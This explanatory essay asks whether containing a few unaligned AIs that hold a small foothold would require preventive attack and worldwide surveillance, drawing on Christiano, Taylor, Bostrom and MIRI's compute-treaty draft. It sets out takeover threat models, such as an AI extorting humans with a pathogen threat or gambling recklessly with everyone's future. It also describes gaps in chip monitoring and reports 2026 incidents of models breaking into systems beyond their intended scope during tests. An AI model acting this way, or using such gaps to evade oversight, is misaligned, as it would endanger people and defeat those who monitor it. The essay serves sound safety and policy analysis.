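# Would containing small unaligned AIs require preventive war and mass surveillance?

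## What is the proportional-share ideal, and how does cheap destruction threaten it?

An unaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Much AI safety research tries to prevent such systems. A smaller body of work is about what happens if most AI systems do what people want but a few unaligned ones gain a foothold, meaning a small but lasting hold on computers, money, machines or human helpers. One modest aim for that situation is the proportional-share ideal, under which each party's influence over the long-run future matches the share of resources it starts with. Humans who start with nearly all the resources would lose only a little influence to unaligned AI. The ideal seems to require no war or world police, because the larger party can keep its lead by competing well.

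Cheap destruction threatens the proportional-share ideal. It is the ability to cause catastrophic harm with far fewer resources than it takes to prevent or repair that harm. A minor holder is any actor, human or AI, that controls a small fraction of the world's resources. If a minor holder has this ability, owning 99% of the world gives little safety, and the other owners may feel driven to watch every minor holder closely or to strike some of them first.

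### The argument from symmetry

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He asks whether humans can then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go, in the long run, to things they like. To argue that they can, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties are in the same position, and each should end up with a hundredth of the total.

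The argument depends on the premise "as effectively as the AI does", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, an equally large group of humans has a counterpart plan that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want from the very long run, whereas an AI with a fixed goal can start building towards it at once. "Stealing" a strategy does not require closely imitating the rival. When the researcher Wei Dai objected that humans might fail to see or understand a cunning plan, Christiano answered that the aligned AI can use whatever procedure its rival used to find the plan, without watching the rival.

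The assumption is plausible for ordinary ways of getting rich, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Christiano also gives a reason to think that relative shares are most of what matters. The range of achievable outcomes depends mainly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet affect, and settling space a few decades sooner makes little difference when astronomical change takes millions of millennia. He concludes that present decisions matter mainly by shifting weight between different preferences "or by causing extinction", and the problem of cheap destruction comes entirely from that second possibility.

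The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each of *n* players chooses an action, and player *i*'s share *s*ᵢ of the prize depends on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact about the world, *X*. The game is unit-sum if no share is negative and the shares add up to 1 whatever *X* is and whatever the players do. It is symmetric if the players' identities don't affect the shares, so that swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. Taylor proves that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, given the other side's policy and regardless of *X*.

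When *k* = 100, the proof is Christiano's story. The opponent holds one hundredth of the players and follows some policy, which may be random. The majority splits into 99 equal blocks, each of which independently draws its actions from the same policy. By symmetry, all hundred blocks expect equal shares. The shares sum to 1, so the opponent expects 1/100 and the majority 99/100. Only the members within a block must act together, so the majority needs no more internal coordination than its opponent has. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and spies can do less damage when the whole majority doesn't have to share a secret.

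The guarantee protects only majorities. Taylor also constructs games in which any majority can take almost everything, so a minor holder has no assured share. A reader of her post pointed out that the bound is tight, because in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds can secure no more than half. Taylor was uneasy about the copying because in the real world the right move depends on a player's position and what it already owns, and it is not obvious how to adapt another agent's policy to one's own circumstances.

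### Where destruction breaks the symmetry

The unit-sum condition is decisive here. Because the shares add up to 1 after every possible combination of moves, no move can shrink the prize. Taylor's theorem therefore excludes destruction by assumption and does not show that agents would gain nothing from it.

Suppose we change the model so that the total is 1 if nobody destroys anything and 0 if somebody does, and the AI's policy carries a 1% chance of destroying everything. If only the AI runs that policy, the expected total is 0.99. If 99 human groups copy it, each with its own independent 1% chance, the expected total is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. Humans still expect 99% of whatever remains, so the symmetry argument holds for proportions, but it fails for amounts, which are what people care about.

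Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. The first is the difficulty of alignment, and four of the others concern destruction.

Human fragility is the plainest asymmetry between people and an unaligned AI. People want to stay alive, and they must survive to decide how to use their flexible influence. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't need anyone to survive to make that decision, so it may be able to threaten human lives without having an equally vulnerable target of its own. A plague that left every factory and computer intact would take no property from humans, but it could make their 99% share useless to them.

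Threats in bargaining are a separate exception, because a threat can benefit whoever makes it even if no one carries it out. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, because they would all prefer some change to an inefficient outcome, but he acknowledges that bargaining can fail. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted the exceptions and put threats of extinction among those that violate Taylor's zero-sum premise. He described their outcomes as unpredictable.

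Recklessness is another threat, because a party that owns little has little to lose from a gamble with everyone's future. Suppose some risky technology would double an AI's holding from 1% to 2%, with a 10% chance of ending everything. The AI would take the bet, since its expected holding rises from 1% to 1.8%. For humans, who hold 99%, a similar bet could add at most one percentage point, while the risk would subtract almost ten in expectation. Finnveden made the general point that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods such as a low risk of extinction, though they benefit from them as much as anyone. Christiano thought recklessness a minor worry because causing extinction is much easier for someone who is trying than for someone who is careless. Wei Dai replied that this only shifts the problem to deliberate extinction, since some people do want to kill everyone, for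 instance to end suffering, and could build an AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage.

The last of the four involves scruples. Humans care about how they acquire resources as well as how much, so an opponent without such scruples has more options. Wei Dai's example is an AI whose most efficient methods involve running large numbers of suffering digital minds. The AI might design its methods this way deliberately, so that decent competitors will not copy them. Christiano was unsure whether an AI could really block imitation this way. A more ordinary example is a party that will poison a river or start a war to gain an advantage over one that will not.

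### Why 99 groups cannot copy the threat

An AI that holds 1% of the world's resources and can release a pathogen capable of killing nearly everyone could demand another 20%. If humans agree, they keep 79%, but if they refuse because they wrongly think it is bluffing, they lose everything.

Suppose one of the 99 human groups tried the same strategy and threatened to release the pathogen unless the AI gave up its 1%. Nobody would believe the threat, because the pathogen would kill that group and the other 98 but could not infect the AI. A different weapon, such as one that ruined the world's industry, would at least hurt the AI, but it would harm humans about 99 times as much. Having all 99 groups make the threat together would not help, because they would still be threatening to destroy their own 99% to gain the AI's 1%.

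If carrying out the AI's threat would also destroy the power stations and chip factories the AI depends on, humans might reasonably call its bluff. The danger therefore depends partly on how much an unaligned AI needs a working human economy. An AI can make the threat credibly if it has its own robots and power supply, or if it places no value on its survival.

Humans can threaten to destroy only the AI's holding, which they could do without hurting themselves. But to carry out that threat, they have to know where the holding is and be able to reach it, which means they are now policing the AI rather than copying it.

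Christiano makes a similar point in closing, that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a concrete example in a summary of the essay, in which humans coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI systems. Shah thought that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep at least that much. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, since a failure to solve alignment would more likely leave unaligned AI with the majority of resources. The most likely route he could see was that people mostly solve the problem but still create unaligned systems by accident, or that malicious actors create them on purpose. Either source could keep producing new systems, so a single successful shutdown would not be enough.

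In the model, stopping an unaligned AI has no drawbacks, because the model leaves out search warrants, mistaken targets and retaliation. In practice, someone has to find a system that has every reason to hide, reach it in time, and keep the power to do this repeatedly. It is unclear whether a share that everyone holds under such supervision should still be called proportional.

Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of work that people do. Byrnes expects the good systems to fail because attack is easier than defence, because people would not trust them enough to let them act, and because resources are limited. He thinks better cybersecurity,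 global coordination and social resilience probably wouldn't be enough to make up the difference. The measures he thinks might work are all extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, handing the defence to friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct, or building a defensive system on a massive scale. But his conclusion depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources a defender needs to counter a given amount used by an attacker, and researchers dispute what that balance is.

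### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the problem for technology in general, starting with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, building a bomb that used one turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

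In Bostrom's account, secrecy fails first because any warning specific enough to persuade other physicists also spreads the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would lead excluded students to guess at the reason, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can assemble a bomb.

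The hypothesis generalises from the story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for watching people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before someone carries it out, even an act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
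- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors follow their own perceived interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

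Bostrom uses easy nukes as his model for a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The less destructive the technology, the easier it must be to use to qualify. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that can kill billions from a single release, one success would be enough to cause the devastation, and Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

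If one person in a million would use such a weapon and ten million people can make it, the expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. A police force that stops nine attacks in ten would still let one through on average. That one attack would destroy a city if the weapon were an easy nuke, and would end humanity if it were the germ.

This scheme needs one adjustment to cover unaligned AI. Bostrom's residual consists of the rare people who would accept great losses to cause destruction. An unaligned AI that does not depend on a living biosphere might lose very little by the same act, and it could have the ordinary strategic motive of removing the only party able to switch it off. It could also benefit from the capability without using it, as the pathogen case shows. Counting only fanatics would then understate the number of actors to worry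 about.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, doom is not certain. He names four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two, and for dangers of the easy-nukes type his reasoning leads to real-time worldwide surveillance.

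### Preventive and preemptive attack

If an enforcer (the state, coalition, institution or AI that does the monitoring and uses the force) finds something alarming, it must also decide how early to strike. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND Corporation study by Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of first strike that people often conflate in political speech. An attacker strikes preemptively when it believes the adversary is about to attack. The study's standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. An attacker strikes preventively when it sees a danger that may arise later and prefers to fight sooner, usually because it expects the balance of strength to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually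 does not accept a preventive one.

Mueller and colleagues treat preemptive and preventive attack as ends of a continuum, which they call anticipatory attack. Anywhere along it, the choice depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much the attacker gains by going first. Near the preemptive end, the enforcer has to establish what an adversary is doing now, while near the preventive end it has to predict what the adversary will be able and willing to do in future, which better spying cannot fully settle.

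Cutting the power to a data centre where a known unaligned AI is ordering the parts of a pathogen would be preemptive, while bombing a data centre because its owner might, in two years' time, train a system that escapes would be preventive. Cheap destruction pushes enforcers towards preventive attacks. When the last step before catastrophe is small, quick and easy to hide, an attack may be visibly imminent only very briefly, or never, and an enforcer that waits for that moment risks being too late. If it moves earlier, it acts on a forecast, often against someone who has done nothing yet.

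## What would have to be watched, and how reliably?

An enforcer that intends to act before a catastrophe has to detect the preparations in time. How reliably it must detect them depends on how many attempts it faces and for how long. It also depends on where the dangerous work happens, which could be anywhere from a warehouse full of chips to a kitchen.

### How few misses an enforcer can afford

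Let *a* be the number of attempts per year that would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped them, and *m* the probability that the enforcer misses a given attempt. The expected number of catastrophes over *T* years is then *amT*. If attempts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number that get through follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that none gets through is exp(−*amT*) and the chance that at least one does is 1 − exp(−*amT*).

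If there are ten attempts a year, the enforcer faces a thousand over a century. To keep the total risk below 1%, *amT* has to stay below about 0.01, so the enforcer can miss no more than roughly one attempt in 100,000. A system that stopped 99% of attempts would let one through every ten years on average, and would have an even chance of failing within seven years. The enforcer can miss a larger share if attempts are rarer or people accept more risk. With one attempt a year and a 10% limit on the risk over the century, it could miss about one in 950.

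An enforcer can miss an attempt by failing to see it, failing to understand it, or arriving too late, and *m* has to cover all of these. Several layers of checks help a great deal if they fail independently. Three layers that each miss one attempt in fifty would together miss one in 125,000. But layers often share a weakness. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their system meets the standard of one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw lets a tenth of all attempts through. With the flaw, a catastrophe within the century is nearly certain, so the 1% chance of a flaw adds about a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, doubling it. Unaligned AIs would have strong reason to look for such a flaw, and copies of one system could share their discoveries.

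An enforcer would also find it hard to prove that it had met the standard. If its system catches all *n* staged attacks in a test, the enforcer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a miss rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 realistic staged attacks without a miss.

Monitoring can reach further and further into ordinary life, and a particular danger forces each extension.

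| What the enforcer watches | How it watches | Danger that forces it to look here |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Power use, satellite images, inspectors on site | Someone trains a new and more dangerous AI |
| Chip ownership and location | Sales records, location signals, audits | Someone builds a hidden data centre from smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Small clusters | Checks on cloud customers, searches of offices and homes | Training gets cheaper, or anyone can download a dangerous model |
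| DNA synthesis and laboratories | Screening of orders, equipment and staff | An AI that nobody has found orders a biological weapon |
| Individuals | Cameras, microphones, automated analysis | The ingredients of a weapon are too common for any supplier to control |

### Large data centres and the MIRI draft

Data centres are the easiest of these to watch. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a town. The most detailed plan for monitoring them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States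 and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

The draft limits training compute, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs to train an AI system. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could already download when they wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

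Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 would need about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for a ban. Someone patient could therefore use a legal cluster to do some medium-sized training undetected, but could not quickly build a model of the banned size.

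Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether the chips were being used to train new models or only to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for inspectors. Their proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence work.

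Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The draft is meant to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence, a different task from finding an unaligned system that already has a foothold. They say that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, and that this would be more invasive.

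### Who owns the chips, and where they are

MIRI's draft requires the coalition to find the chips that already exist, because watching known data centres is not enough if someone can build one the coalition doesn't know about. New production will soon outnumber these chips, but Scher and colleagues reason that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 50,000 are enough for a dangerous training run, it doesn't matter whether they are 5% of the world's stock or 0.5%. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, informants and short-notice inspections.

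Existing policy is much narrower. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have tried to get around the restrictions. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The case strengthened support in Congress for the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to provide a way to check where advanced chips are.

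At the start of December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The methods the bill allows are site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Signals are the hardest to evade. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a hundredth of a second means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they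 could do this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The company's trade association had publicly called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible.

Even if perfectly enforced, the Chip Security Act would leave an enforcer worried about unaligned AI with large gaps. The House committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), covers chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it does not reach those inside the United States. It gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable method, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. According to Infobae, the law would reveal where a chip is but could not switch it off. Foster plans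 to propose a stricter system next year, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it, since a customer can rent computing power from another continent. The United States has begun to regulate such rentals, again with China in mind. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a Commerce Department rule, effective from 19 November 2026, that requires some overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. The rule might not apply to an unaligned AI that rented servers through a shell company headquartered elsewhere.

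### Why a compute threshold decays

A limit on compute limits ability only indirectly. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take about 10²² in a little over four years. If the treaty's thresholds stay the same, that model will have moved from the banned range to the unmonitored range.

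The permitted clusters become dangerous on the same schedule. A training run that now takes 16 H100s five years would take them about two months after three years of such progress. After four years, a single H100 could finish it in a year. The enforcer can lower its thresholds to keep up, but each time it would have to supervise more machines, including smaller ones. Scher and colleagues conclude that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is their main argument for restricting research.

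The speed of the decay is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about seven years instead of four. These experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in MIRI's ban, so the result may not apply to large models. But if it does, a ban on research into algorithms would not stop most of the decay unless it also covered collecting and filtering text, which many more people know how to do.

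Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

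What the acceleration implies for a compute limit depends on its cause. An inspector counting chips would have noticed if OpenAI had used far more of them, but not if it had got more out of each one. OpenAI's explanation in *Perplexity and Intelligence* mixes both causes. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commentator, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the early stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, the acceleration was a single jump, after which the old trend might resume.

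The measurement is also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi thinks this unlikely. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledged in a later note that two broad indices of AI ability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The data are a good reason not to rely on a steady factor of three, but they do not establish that compute thresholds now decay seven times faster.

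OpenAI proposes a different kind of limit, under which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. This would account for efficiency gains because it measures the result of training rather than the chips used. But it leaves out whatever a model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but scores of 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on loss is also much harder to verify, because an inspector can estimate compute from a building's chips and power supply but needs access to the model itself to measure loss. Such a limit might work among a few cooperating companies, but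 inspectors could not enforce it against a hidden owner.

### Small clusters, public models and footholds

Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so monitoring would have to cover small clusters even if thresholds never fell. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

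Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best commercial ones. For each downloadable model, he found when a publicly available commercial model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

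If a commercial model turned out to have a catastrophic ability, an enforcer could therefore expect something similar to be freely available within a few months. The enforcer would have to extend its monitoring in that time from a handful of companies to everyone with enough hardware. Raschka notes that companies have stronger models in private than the ones they have released, so an enforcer with access to those would get somewhat more warning. An agreement to stop publishing the most capable weights would also help, but it would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

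Hardware requirements still offer some protection. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one recommended set-up with 64 or more AI chips, and another with at least eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. The best downloadable model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on the same index. So running a leading model at full strength takes a small cluster, which is easier to notice than a laptop but far harder than a data centre. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft permits would fit in two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts, roughly the load of two or three home car chargers, which neither satellites nor electricity companies would pick out.

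An unaligned AI could rent a cluster or break into one instead of buying hardware. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One case was a breach of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's misalignment report on the breach.

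These incidents show that models can take the first step towards a foothold, which is getting into machines their operators did not mean them to enter. No criminal was directing the models, and the organisations involved specialise in AI and were running tests at the time. The amount of compute gave no warning, because testing a model looks much like any other use of it. The leading companies' models are not the only ones with this skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

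But to gain a lasting foothold after breaking in, an AI would have to keep its access once the owner started looking for it, copy itself or something like itself elsewhere, and pay for the machines it ran on. The incidents do not show models doing all of this, or that any model had the goal of doing so. A system told to attack computers in a test may attack the wrong ones because it pursues the task recklessly. That is dangerous, but it is different from quietly accumulating resources for years. An enforcer also can't use the incidents to work out what share of cases it would miss, because the known cases are only the ones somebody noticed.

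### Laboratories and DNA synthesis

An enforcer that cannot find every unaligned AI can still try to stop the ones it misses from obtaining weapons. Pathogens are the obvious worry, because making one takes very little compute compared with the harm it can do. But someone must do the physical work of supplying the DNA and growing and handling the organism, and an AI without robots would need to hire or deceive people to do it.

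DNA suppliers are a natural place to monitor because they can check both the sequence and the customer for each order. In 2018 a Canadian group led by David Evans reported rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial company. Bostrom suggests keeping synthesis a service, provided by a small number of closely monitored companies, with no general right to buy a synthesis machine. He would also screen people who work in certain laboratories and require licences for amateurs.

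This kind of monitoring affects far fewer people than watching everyone's computers, and nobody has to determine whether a customer is a person, a company or an AI acting through one. But it only works if the weapon requires something scarce. Bostrom expects a new and destructive technique to require special equipment and training at first, so vetting a few laboratories could delay misuse by several years. As the technique gets easier, more people can use it outside those laboratories. If the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his story about easy nuclear weapons, there is no scarce supply to monitor, and the enforcer has to watch the people who might put them together.

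### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a possible way to watch everyone, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

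The names are plainly ironic, but Bostrom takes the feasibility seriously. He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. That was not quite right at market exchange rates when he published it in 2019. Monitoring about 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion, or 1.2% of a world GDP of about $88 trillion. At purchasing-power rates, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was about $135 trillion and the share 0.8%.

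By 2026 the claim holds whether the world economy is measured at market or purchasing-power rates. With 8.3 billion people, the cost is $1.16 trillion, which is about 0.9% of roughly $125 trillion at market rates, or 0.5% of roughly $220 trillion at purchasing-power rates. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras, chips and servers, which are traded internationally, while purchasing-power rates are better for the wages of local officers.

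The $140 figure is less certain, since Bostrom offers it as a condition, not an estimate. One modest video stream of a megabit a second fills about four terabytes a year. At $15 a terabyte, storing that would cost $60 per person. This covers only one stream, though the tag has several cameras, and it excludes the tag, the network, the analysis and the officers. An operator could save money by deleting uneventful footage quickly, but it would then lose the chance to reconstruct a plot it had failed to recognise. Still, even a cost several times higher than $140 would be comparable to what the world spends on its armed forces. If cheap means of destruction threatened everyone's life, cost would probably not prevent such a system.

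According to Bostrom, whether the system would work depends on how long a weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from permitted activity. A tag might show someone assembling a bomb from glass and metal, but it would be much less useful for telling whether a biologist pipetting clear liquids is making a vaccine or a plague. Because people wear the tags, the system can catch an unaligned AI only through its human helpers. An AI with its own robots, or one whose helpers each did a harmless-looking part of the job, could escape detection, so the enforcer would also need to monitor chips.

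### False alarms

Any system that searches a large population for a very rare kind of person will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose there is one plotter in a population of a million, and monitoring flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It will usually catch the plotter, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so about 99.9% of those flagged will be innocent.

Applied to 8.3 billion people, the same rates would flag about 8.3 million innocent people and 8,200 plotters, and would miss 83 plotters. If each of those 83 could release a pandemic, the system would have failed. These figures assume that each person is assessed only once. If the 0.1% false-positive rate applied independently each day, nearly a third of innocent people would be flagged at least once within a year.

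Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also imagines governments locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. These standards are nearly the same, since a group of people who each have a 1% chance of guilt would include about 99 innocents for every plotter. To meet even these standards, the system in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

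An alarm need not lead to jail, because officers could investigate all 1,000 people and clear most of them. If they cleared nine in ten of the innocent, they would reach Bostrom's ratio. But investigators also clear some guilty people by mistake. If they cleared 1% of real plotters, the overall miss rate would double to about 2%.

This tension between misses and false alarms gets much worse at the reliability the earlier formula requires. A detector in effect gives everyone a suspicion score and flags those above some cut-off, so lowering the cut-off to miss fewer plotters also flags more innocent people. Suppose the scores of plotters and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cut-off gives the example's 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate. Lowering that cut-off until the detector misses only one plotter in 100,000 would mean flagging about one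 innocent person in eight. A better detector would flag fewer, and real scores would not follow exact bell curves. But going from 99% to 99.999% means cutting misses a thousandfold, and an enforcer that tried to do this by lowering the cut-off would soon be investigating a large part of the population.

False alarms about machines do less damage than false alarms about people. Inspecting a thousand harmless server rooms wastes money and annoys the owners, but nobody goes to prison. There are also far fewer clusters of advanced chips than people, so an enforcer would want to rely as much as possible on measures aimed at chips and laboratories, and watch individuals only if those measures could not contain the danger.

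### How well monitoring has worked

Inspectors and spies have searched for secret weapons programmes for decades, with some serious failures. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was pursuing a secret uranium-enrichment programme, with part of the research at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors were visiting. National intelligence services did little better. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the air campaign, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, while inspectors later identified more than twenty. The agency afterwards gained wider rights to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. MIRI's draft applies the same lesson by providing for challenge inspections and requiring that undeclared chips be found.

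Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because the Syrians had disguised its shape. Israeli and American intelligence obtained photographs from inside only in 2007, not long before the reactor could have started. Israel bombed it that September. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had known nothing of the project, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

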